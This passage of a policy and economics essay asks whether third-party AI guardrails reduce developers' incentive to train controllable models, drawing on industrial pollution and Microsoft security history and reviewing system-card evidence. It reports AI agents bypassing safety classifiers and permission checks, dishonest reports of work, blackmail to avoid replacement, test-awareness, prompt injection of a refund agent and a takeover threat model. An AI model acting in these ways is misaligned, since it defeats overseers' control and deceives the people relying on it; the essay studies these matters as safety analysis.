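Even for the first group, these calculations probably overstate the effect, because both models assume that safety matters to a developer only because it affects what customers pay. Developers also sell their own assistants and agents, whose failures can embarrass them directly. On the other hand, the models assume that a customer can satisfy a safety rule only by being safe. If the agency can satisfy a regulator with a certificate and tidy logs, it has less reason to pay for safety of any kind.

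### Which rules would reach the developer?

In Tsoy's example, heavier liability for customers does not lead the developer to do more safety work, though many people expect that it eventually would. When mistakes cost the agencies twice as much, each adds 65 examples of its own instead of 40, and the developer still collects 400. The same happens when the law sets a stricter minimum for the finished product. The agencies respond this way even though this market has no filters, because adding their own examples is cheaper than paying the developer for more. The developer responds to such pressure only where it already does all of the safety work, as it would for agencies that cannot train.

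Moving part of the existing liability to the developer may not help either. Tsoy shows that if the two sides can bargain over both the fee and the customer's safety work, the developer raises its fee to cover the new risk, and both sides invest and earn the same as before. This result depends on real bargaining. A small agency on standard terms cannot promise the developer that it will take precautions, so a developer that shares the liability would have more reason to make the model itself safe. Adding new liability on top of the old encourages safety work if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it also makes AI less profitable, which reduces the gain from investing in it.

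A minimum standard for the model itself works more directly. In the first game, requiring the developer to reach 0.50 raises total safety from 0.50 to 0.75, because the customer still adds its usual 0.25. In Tsoy's market, requiring the developer to collect 900 examples more than doubles its effort, but each agency then does less and the total stays at 60. The total would rise only if the developer had to collect more than 3,600. In both analyses, such a rule moves safety work into the model, but a moderate rule makes the product safer only in the first.

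When a filter is bought from outside, this means the standard has to apply to the model with its filters switched off. If a regulator tests only the finished system, the developer or the customer can pass by adding a filter. The AI Act's technical standards are unfinished and could still apply to the model without its filters or only to the finished system.

Given the difference in when the developer is paid, a second kind of rule could require developers to publish comparable test results before customers sign contracts. A less safe model would then sell for less, so the developer could not neglect safety at its customers' expense so easily, and regulators could leave the level of safety to the market. But publication would not solve the problem in Tsoy's market, where customers already know how safe the model is and still pay no more than their own alternative would cost.

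A subsidy can also go to the developer. In the example, halving the developer's costs raises its investment from 400 to 1,600, but the agencies again cut back and the total does not change. The public pays for the subsidy, whereas strict standards reduce the industry's profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive a developer out of the market.

Minimum standards for both the model and the finished product therefore look like the best combination, because they keep the developer and its customers from leaving safety entirely to each other. This matches the last row of the first table, although the exact numbers there depend on an extremely simple game.

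### Would developers have done the work anyway?

A related argument concerns safety work in general, including work that outsiders do for free. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis (now more than ever)*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that AI companies fund safety as long as another dollar spent on it earns them at least as much as a dollar spent on making their models more capable. If an outsider supplies safety work that a company would have paid for, the company can spend the money on something else, so the outsider adds roughly nothing and may even help the company develop more capable AI faster.

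The post is about grants and careers, but its argument also applies to some external tools. If a start-up builds a detector for planted instructions a few months before a developer would have built one, its lasting effect may be small. The effect is larger if the developer would never have built one, or would have built something that only hid the problem. The post accepts that people who care about severe risks may do the same job better than a company following its commercial interests, and that ignoring this argument has probably not led to many bad funding decisions so far.

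The second part of the argument is that visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work. The extra work prevents failures, awareness fades, and safety work declines again. The author compares this to a thermostat but concedes that the real process is slow and jerky. The process responds to the failures people see, so safety work can settle at far too low a level if the most dangerous problems stay hidden, for example because an AI system only pretends to be well behaved.

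On this view, a filter that quietly stops fraudulent refunds also removes the incidents that might have led to stricter rules for developers. The post's author draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this and divides the future into three phases:

- **Phase 1:** AI systems could not take over the world even if nobody restrained them.
- **Phase 2:** they could take over without outside controls, but the controls hold them back.
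- **Phase 3:** they could take over despite the controls, so safety depends on what the systems themselves are disposed to do.

In the first phase, outside controls mainly suppress useful warnings, and the author would prefer that companies not yet apply some of them. From the second phase on, controls are essential. The author recommends that funders support political advocacy and ways to verify treaties, which do not hide early failures. This concern also applies less to more ambitious research on aligning future systems, because that research does little to prevent failures today.

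This plan requires someone to recognise the start of the second phase in time, and the author admits not knowing how long it takes to put controls in place. It also means letting people suffer losses that a cheap filter could have prevented, in the hope that legislators notice and respond well.

There is some evidence that legislators do notice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, reports that members of the US Congress introduced two bipartisan bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and its sponsors cited the break-in. The FRONTIER Act would require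 risk management, independent audits and incident reports. Both bills target developers, not their customers. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and the FRONTIER Act built on a draft from June, so the incident cannot have been its origin.

The break-in also shows a limit of the thermostat argument when applied to external tools. It happened while OpenAI was testing its own agents, so no filter at a travel agency could have prevented or hidden it. The incidents that customers' filters suppress, such as a stolen €400 refund, are much less likely to reach Congress. They matter more to the customers, who might have complained or switched developers without the filters.

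A tool can also block a harmful action and keep a record of the attempt, as the agency's tool did with forty payments. The warning in that record is lost only if nobody outside the agency hears of it. A duty to report blocked attempts to the developer, or to publish the totals, would keep up the pressure on developers to build safety into their models without requiring anyone to lose money.

### Can governments require what nobody sells?

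Founders of AI safety companies argue the opposite, that selling safety makes strong rules possible. A government that wants to require a safeguard needs to know that it exists, works outside a laboratory and is affordable for ordinary companies. Carmakers sold seat belts for years before governments required them. Without products on the market, an AI company can tell legislators that a proposed duty is technically impossible, and few legislators could prove it wrong.

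The founders also doubt that someone else would have done the work anyway. Profitable gaps in a market can stay open for years until a capable team works on them, and a safeguard that arrives six months earlier protects people for six more months. Paying customers show which problems matter in practice, whereas a research group can spend years on a problem that nobody has. Several companies along the path of a request can check an AI agent's actions, just as banks, card networks and payment processors all check for fraud, so it would be wasteful to rely on the developer alone.

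These are good reasons to have external tools, and the AI Act's state-of-the-art test gives the main one legal force. But the people making the argument would profit from its acceptance, and commercial pressure can lead a safety company to sell quick certificates if that is what its customers will pay for.

The main weakness of regulation as a reply to the claim that third-party tools absorb demand for controllable AI is that governments can most easily require the filters companies already sell. A mature market makes such a requirement easier to impose, and the duty to install the filters would normally fall on customers. In both economic models, rules that bind only customers are a poor way to get safety built into AI models, and cheap tools can make those rules even less effective.

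Companies that sell tests, unlike those that sell filters, could help a regulator set a minimum standard for models with their filters off. The regulator would need an affordable, repeatable way to measure, for example, how often a model obeys planted instructions. A start-up that sells such a measurement to travel agencies today could give the regulator the means to impose the standard on developers later.

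## What happened in other industries when compliance could be bought as an add-on?

Economic models can show how filters might weaken developers' reasons to train safer AI, but not how often this happens. Two older industries provide some evidence. Factories can filter their waste or change the process that produces it, and computer users spent years protecting insecure software with products from other companies.

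### Filters and cleaner processes in factories

A coal-fired power station can fit a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke before it leaves the chimney. This is end-of-pipe control, because it leaves the process that creates the pollution unchanged. The station can instead burn coal with less sulphur, so that less sulphur dioxide forms. Changing the process in this way is called cleaner production, or process-integrated control. Adding a guardrail to an AI model is like fitting a scrubber, while training the model further is like changing the process.

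In *End‐of‐pipe or cleaner production?* (2007), Frondel, Horbach and Rennings studied which option manufacturers chose and why. They used an OECD survey covering Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Norway and the United States. About 4,200 facilities with more than 50 employees answered it in early 2003. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, who used the same survey in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (2009), reported a response rate of roughly a quarter.

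Frondel and colleagues found that 76.8 per cent of facilities invested mainly in cleaner production, mostly in new processes and less in new products. Most manufacturers evidently changed how they worked even though they could buy filters. But the figure counts facilities rather than money spent, and it relies on managers' descriptions of their own investments.

Companies' reasons for choosing between the two fit the absorption claim better. Regulation and its strictness mattered more for end-of-pipe equipment, while cost savings, general management systems and environmental management tools tended to favour cleaner production. A factory that wastes less solvent also buys less of it, whereas a filter usually only adds cost. Frondel and colleagues therefore suggested making cleaner production relatively cheaper, for instance by charging for waste and energy use.

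These are correlations, and the strictest rules may apply to pollutants that no cleaner process can avoid. Strict rules also do not always favour filters. Lanoie and colleagues cite research on American paper mills in which stricter air and water rules encouraged investment in cleaner production, though this partly displaced investment that would have raised productivity.

### Does it matter how the rule is written?

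A technology standard requires a factory to use particular equipment. A performance standard limits how much the factory may pollute but lets it choose the method. A pollution tax charges it for each unit of pollution. The business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to innovate, sometimes enough to repay the cost of complying. Lanoie and colleagues tested this by asking facilities whether they had a research budget specifically for environmental matters, and only 9.3 per cent did.

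Facilities that described their rules as very strict were more likely to have such a budget. If 9.3 per cent of facilities under moderately strict rules had one, the estimates imply about 14 per cent under very strict rules and 6 per cent under lax ones. Facilities where performance standards were important were also more likely to have one, but technology standards made no clear difference. Lanoie and colleagues explain that a company has little reason to look for a better method when the rule prescribes which one to use. Taxes made no clear difference either, perhaps because they were rare and low. The rules did not appear to pay for themselves, since facilities under very strict rules were less likely to report a profit.

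Companies can spend research money on better filters as well as cleaner processes. In 1990, the United States replaced a technology standard for sulphur dioxide with permits that companies could trade. According to a study that Lanoie and colleagues cite, the change encouraged both new ways of blending fuel and more efficient scrubbers. A flexible rule therefore favours the cheapest method. If the AI Act's technical standards prescribe a particular filter, companies have little reason to look for other methods. If the standards instead require a result from the finished system, developers will train the model to achieve it only where training is cheaper than filtering.

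Rules that spare existing equipment can also delay improvement. Another study in the same review found that air pollution rules led American electric utilities to keep old equipment longer in the 1970s. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market gives companies a similar reason to keep an old model.

The comparison with pollution has two serious weaknesses. A factory itself chooses between the filter and the new process, and it keeps the savings. In AI, the travel agency buys the filter, but only the developer can train the model. The agency therefore gets the savings from fewer wrong refunds, unless the developer can charge for them. The factory's choice is closer to a developer's choice between training its model and putting its own filter in front of it.

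Pollution is also much easier to measure. An inspector can put an instrument in the chimney and read the amount of sulphur dioxide, whatever happens inside the plant. The share of planted instructions that a model obeys depends on which instructions the tester chooses, and attackers keep inventing new ones. The model's correct behaviour is also harder to specify, because a request to change a refund account may be legitimate from the agency's manager and fraudulent from a hotel's email.

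### Why software makers neglected security

Software is a closer match because one company makes the product and another often sells the protection. By the late 1990s, computer users could buy antivirus programs, which look for malicious software, and firewalls, which block unwanted network connections. Many of the protected computers ran Microsoft Windows.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained why software makers had invested so little in security. An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it and more companies write programs for it, and switching to another is expensive. One seller therefore tends to win most of the market, so arriving early can be worth more than being secure. Strict security also makes it harder for other companies to write programs for the system, so the seller leaves much of it out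 and users bear the cost.

Customers could not correct this by paying more for secure products, because they could not tell which products were secure. Anderson compared this to a used-car market where half the cars are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are left for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

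Independent testing is the usual remedy, but its reliability depends on who pays the tester. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products' security, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can look for the most lenient one. An older American scheme avoided this problem because the government relied on the results and ran the tests itself. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a later paper in which Anderson and a colleague wrote that some schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than ones chosen at random. A regulator that wants to test models with their filters off would face the same problem if developers chose and paid the testers.

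Anderson also showed that legal responsibility can matter more than security spending. When an American customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks became careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

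Software makers would have had most of these reasons to neglect security even if nobody had sold antivirus software. The software precedent therefore shows that a large add-on market can exist alongside insecure products, but not that the add-ons caused the neglect.

### What changed at Microsoft

In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's products. Code Red sent web servers a request too long for the memory set aside to hold it, and the excess data let the worm take control. Ordinary firewalls did little to stop it because public web servers have to accept requests from strangers. Antivirus programs that scanned files missed Code Red because it stayed in memory. Microsoft had released a fix about a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it.

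Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, says in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to reconsider using Microsoft's web server. They could switch to Apache, which was free and popular, but replacing Windows on every desk was much harder.

Users had complained loudly for quite some time, but Microsoft had patched individual programs and left the basic design alone, according to an analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002). When Microsoft did set out to repair its reputation for poor security, it was also about to launch .NET, a major new platform for building software, Fisher reported in *Gates* (2002).

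In October 2001, Microsoft's .NET team paused development, trained its engineers in security and searched for flaws. On 15 January 2002, the company's chairman, Bill Gates, sent all employees a memo telling them to choose security when it conflicted with new features. He wrote that "all those great features won’t matter unless customers trust our software", as quoted by IT World Canada. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and considered it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide citing the *New York Times*, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

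Microsoft did much more than fix individual bugs. It gave its compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, an option that detects some attempts to overwrite memory. Later versions of Windows stopped programs from running code in areas of memory meant for data and placed parts of a program at unpredictable addresses. Other companies' programmers could turn on many of these defences with a few settings. Microsoft also created the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of requirements for its product teams that included working out how an attacker might exploit a design. Before that, a small team of specialists had advised one product group at a time, which Howard says worked well but could not cover the whole company.

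Most of this history comes from people who worked on the changes, but outsiders saw progress too. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* reports that, ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside Microsoft agreed that the company had made Windows significantly harder to compromise. James Forshaw, a security researcher who contributed to Microsoft's anniversary article, thinks exploitable bugs are harder to find now, but there are more places to look for them.

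Microsoft entered the antivirus market after it had begun these changes. It bought the Romanian antivirus company GeCAD in 2003 and started selling a subscription product, OneCare, in 2006. It replaced this with a free program in 2009 and built full antivirus protection into Windows 8 in 2012. While it was charging for OneCare, Microsoft released Windows Vista, which introduced unpredictable memory addresses. Selling the add-on evidently didn't stop Microsoft from improving Windows, even though it gave the company a reason to leave flaws there, much as a developer that sells filters has a reason to leave flaws in its model. Nobody knows whether Microsoft would have improved Windows faster without OneCare.

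### The campaign for secure design

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later tried to get the whole software industry to make similar changes. It published its secure-by-design principles in April 2023 and followed them with a voluntary pledge, which 68 vendors initially signed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop reported that signatories promised to work for a year towards goals such as reducing default passwords and eliminating whole classes of flaws. By April 2025, about 300 companies had signed.

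That month, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had helped lead the campaign, resigned during wider cuts to the agency. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) described the campaign's future as in limbo. CISA's acting director said the approach would "evolve" but the agency remained committed to the principles, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA still promotes secure design, and in August 2026 it again urged software makers to remove whole classes of flaws.

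Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports the review's finding that 41.5 per cent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Zorz also notes that the review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges achieved less than hoped. The 41.5 per cent figure cannot show whether the pledge changed the companies that signed it, because the catalogue also covers other companies and older code.

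CISA also encourages customers to make security a condition of their contracts and to ask vendors which classes of flaws they have eliminated. That question could turn a compliance questionnaire into demand for a better product. Lord and Zabierek, who want to change the incentives more broadly, launched a nonprofit in November 2026. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026), they argue that the industry rewards speed over safety and leaves customers to absorb the cost of defects they did not create.

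The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding security requirements for manufacturers of hardware and software products, and their first reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the Act will make products more secure.

### When did makers change the product anyway?

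Microsoft changed its engineering after attacks that its customers' add-ons did not stop. At the time, some customers could leave, and the company needed their trust to sell a new platform. If the same conditions matter in AI, developers will work hardest on failures that get past filters and that customers can trace to the model.

In both industries, it also mattered whether the change benefited the company making it. Factories changed their processes largely to save money, and Microsoft wanted to keep its customers. A frontier developer benefits similarly if better control lets it sell more capable agents, even when no law requires the training. Management mattered too. Factories with good management systems were more likely to choose cleaner production, and Gates could order thousands of programmers to stop work on new features.

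But Microsoft was slow to act. Gates's memo came more than five years after the best-known public guide to attacks that overwrite memory, published in November 1996. Supporters of the absorption claim could argue that antivirus programs and firewalls contributed to the delay. Anderson's explanation makes this less convincing, because speed, lock-in and customers' inability to judge security would have delayed the change anyway. The same uncertainty applies to AI, because even if developers improve their models, external tools may have delayed the improvements.

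AI developers cannot copy Microsoft's most effective measures directly. Writing outside the memory set aside for a request is always an error, so a compiler can add a check for it throughout a program. No comparable check makes a model ignore every instruction that lacks authority. Training can make models follow such instructions less often, but it may not stop them entirely. Deployers therefore have a stronger reason to keep a filter than users of software whose maker has removed a whole class of flaws.

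A developer that runs its model on its own computers has one advantage that Microsoft lacked in 2001. It can replace the model for all its customers at once, including those who never bought a filter. Code Red spread through servers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's available fix.

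## Have frontier developers changed their training to make models easier to control?

Microsoft changed its engineering only after worms got past its customers' firewalls and antivirus programs. Frontier developers publish enough test results to show whether they too are waiting for their customers' defenses to fail. If the training claim is right, and customers' filters remove the reason to build controllable models, we would expect developers neither to measure the properties that deployers need nor to train models to have them.

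The travel agency needs a model that obeys the right party when instructions conflict, ignores instructions planted in emails, keeps to required formats and limits, and faithfully reports its reasoning. Most of the evidence on these properties comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers choose most of the tests in them, so results from outside testers deserve more weight.

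### Obeying the right party

A model has to learn that the agency's standing instructions outrank a customer's message, which outranks a line in a hotel's email. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an April 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, described a way to teach this. The researchers generated examples in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. When the two were compatible, it learned to follow both. The trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks much better, including kinds not in its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

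OpenAI then built this ranking into its Model Spec and, by February 2025, had begun testing how well its models followed it, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

The training continued with IH-Challenge, a set of reinforcement learning exercises that OpenAI researchers released in March 2026. The exercises use conflicts simple enough for a program to score. Training on them raised GPT-5 mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. That is a clear gain in the skill the agency needs, but a model that gets about one conflict in 17 wrong still needs a limit on the refunds it can issue.

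Anthropic's results show no such trend. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model sold with two sets of safeguards, reports a test of 112 harmful computer tasks, such as collecting people's data without authorisation. The model should refuse them because Anthropic's usage policy outranks the user. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7 per cent, and three other Claude models from 2026 refused between 84.7 and 93.8 per cent. In a similar test with harmful coding requests, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent and the other three between 83.6 and 90.7 per cent.

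Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authority it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. At the travel agency, a thief could exploit this weakness by writing to the refund agent and pretending to be the manager.

Making a model more obedient can hurt the people who talk to it. Mythos 5.1 more often follows a business's instruction to state something false when it judges the harm to be low. A travel agency that wants its chatbot to tell every customer that the hotel is nearly full, even when it isn't, would find this model easier to control, but its customers would be worse off.

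### Resisting planted instructions

Anthropic has worked on prompt injection, although the training claim implies that developers will neglect it because it is the weakness that guardrails most obviously cover.

Early in 2026, Anthropic's models were still easy to mislead. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, gives figures from a test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attack succeeded about 18 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and about 14 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in February. Against Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, the rate was 0.1 per cent, and it stayed close to zero even when the attacker could try 100 times. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, also resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, though it refused more legitimate cybersecurity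 requests.

Gray Swan's newer test contains 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer. The attacker tries to make the agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing those that worked against several models. The table gives the chance, reported by Anthropic in September, that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

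| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other frontier models | – | – | 24–53% |

Filters do not explain the improvement. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic's general classifiers were on, and in 23 per cent of runs they passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But attacks succeeded about equally often against both models, once in 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and four times in 5,471 with Fable 5.1.

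In the earlier example, the agency lost €20,000 a year because its model followed 5 per cent of planted instructions. If the model followed only 0.1 per cent, the agency would lose €400 a year, and the guardrail would save it only €320. Better training and guardrails can therefore each take away the other's market.

Real losses could be higher because the test uses a fixed set of attacks, while a thief can invent new ones and adapt them to the agency's software. A model trained on attacks from similar competitions will also do better on this test than against an unfamiliar method. Models remain most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where attacks succeed 4.1 per cent of the time after 15 attempts. The comparison between companies is imperfect because Anthropic reports only models that the competitors had not attacked directly, and other companies' models may have had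 extra protections switched on.

Even so, the differences between developers are hard to reconcile with the training claim. Customers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can all buy the same guardrails, so if those guardrails determined how much developers trained against prompt injection, the three companies' models should be about equally vulnerable to it. Something that differs between the companies, such as their priorities, products or methods, must matter more.

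Anthropic uses filters as well as training. It says many of its products check tool outputs for planted instructions. In Claude Code, its programming agent, a classifier also blocks potentially dangerous actions by default, so an attack has to get past both. The company evidently thinks training and filtering are worth combining.

### Keeping to formats and limits

The agency's software can issue a refund only if the model supplies a booking number, an amount and an account in the right format. In 2023, models often failed to do this, and customers worked around the failures with open-source tools, careful instructions and repeated requests. These external workarounds were good enough for many purposes.

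In August 2024 OpenAI announced Structured Outputs, which combined two methods to make a model's output follow a required format. The company first trained a new version of GPT-4o on complicated formats. This model scored 93 per cent on OpenAI's test, compared with less than 40 per cent for a GPT-4 model from 2023. OpenAI then added software that removes, at each step, every token that would break the format, which raised the score to 100 per cent. OpenAI said that training alone had not made the model reliable enough for the businesses that built on it.

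This is the clearest case of a developer changing its training to meet customers' needs, and it did so even though customers already had workarounds. But the last seven points came from constraining the output, not from better training. The case also concerns only the output's format, and a correctly formatted refund can still go to the wrong person.

Limits on what an agent may do are harder to enforce this way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. But its monitoring of internal use found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, and judged that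 the model was trying to finish the user's task.

Agents produce many outputs per job, so these cases can add up even at that low rate. A company that generates 10 million outputs a month could have up to 1,000 of them. The motive isn't very reassuring either, because a refund agent that gets around a broken approval check to help a customer has still spent the agency's money without permission.

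### Giving a faithful account

Developers have made progress on getting models to report accurately what they did, which is one kind of faithfulness. Another is whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually determined its answer.

In one test, the rate at which models wrote dishonest summaries of their own programming work fell from 65.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6 per cent for Fable 5. These figures come from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's June system card. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

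People who use these models for long projects are less satisfied. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models whose reports convince reviewers that the models have succeeded when they have not. These reports sometimes fooled even AI reviewers explicitly told to look for that exact kind of cheating. When a model starts its own reviewers, it sometimes instructs them in ways that make the review milder. Short tests may miss these problems, because a false claim in a short summary is much easier to spot than one in a report on several days' work.

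A model's written reasoning has become a less complete guide to how it solves problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Deployers who rent a model cannot use these methods, and they often receive only a summary of its written reasoning.

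So the agency can now rely somewhat more on the agent's report that it paid €400, but less on its explanation of why.

### Does the training carry over to new situations?

A developer cannot train a model on every email a travel agency might receive, so training makes the model controllable only if it also changes how the model behaves in situations the developer did not think of.

In a 2025 test, a model acting as a company's email agent learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude did so and what would stop it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. Outside conversations, the model apparently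 fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also included good reasons for the AI's choice, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this data.

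A very different set of examples, in which the person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

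Training on the advice data also improved results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, but training on the dilemmas themselves did not. Anthropic had already seen the danger of training a model on scenarios close to a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, and neither did Claude Opus 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations, which a deployer who compared only their blackmail scores would have missed.

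For the travel agency, these results suggest that training a model on thousands of fraudulent refund emails might protect it against such emails and little else. A model that has learned why a stranger's text carries no authority might also ignore instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this, and most of their experiments used smaller models.

Other researchers have had less success. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its post-training. The documents changed its answers to questions close to their content, but neither set measurably changed its behavior as an agent compared with a model trained without them. Anthropic found that documents of this kind can improve agents' behavior when followed by training on simple conversations. In a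 simplified version of that experiment, models learned different values from identical examples, depending on which description of their values they had read first. The documents worked less well alone than with the examples, which may partly explain why the results differ.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, the company had better methods but no dependable way to make good behaviour carry over to new contexts.

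Models may also behave better in tests because they recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators looked inside the model during simulated conversations, and in 43 per cent of them a judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, part of the improvement in behavioural audits may come from models getting better at recognising audits.

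### What developers study, and what they leave alone

Published research gives a wider view of developers' priorities than a handful of tests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities. A language model helped identify 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability and sort these into eight categories.

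The companies focused increasingly on testing models before release and on alignment, which here means shaping a model's behaviour through post-training. Academics did most of the work on bias. Only about 4 per cent of the companies' papers (67, adjusted for shared authorship) dealt with risks that appear once AI is in real use, such as errors in medicine and finance, persuasion, misinformation and invented facts. The share for universities was only slightly higher, at 6 per cent. Only four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering.

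These priorities are almost the reverse of what the training claim predicts. The companies studied the model and left the filters around it to others. Strauss and colleagues criticize this, arguing that commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk lead companies to treat the model as the source of danger and neglect how people use it. They also point out that the safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing when a business pays for access to the same model, and that almost nobody has studied how well businesses replace them.

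The study covers publications, not training budgets, and Google DeepMind may have been holding back more of its work for competitive reasons. Its keyword search for risks can miss papers that use other terms, and its sample ends before most of the improvements in agents' behaviour. Still, it shows one way customers' problems may not reach developers. Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations covered users of its own app but not businesses that rented the model.

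### Where developers use filters instead of training

Developers' own products provide the best evidence that filters can replace training. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has additional classifiers that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Approved customers can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions. If Anthropic had trained the model itself to refuse all such requests, it could not have offered the same model to both groups.

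Anthropic thus relies on classifiers for part of the model's safety because they are easier to remove, and it accepts that they will also block some harmless work. Safety in these fields therefore depends heavily on software around the model, as it does when an agency buys a guardrail.

Anthropic has also made quick repairs outside training. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it had found weaknesses in some areas of child safety. It largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions in its own app, because this was faster than training, and said it was working on the weaknesses in training for later models. Customers who used the models in their own products did not automatically get those instructions.

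The instructions were still useful in September. Anthropic found that, without them, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. This shows that a developer can release a model that is weaker in some respects when it expects safeguards around the model to help. It does not show that the June repair delayed the training, because the finding covers many subjects besides child safety. A developer could also rely on its customers' guardrails, but it can only guess what they have installed, whereas it controls its own filters and knows whether they are on.

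### What caused the changes?

Anthropic and OpenAI have described why they changed their training, and the order of events provides a partial check on what they say.

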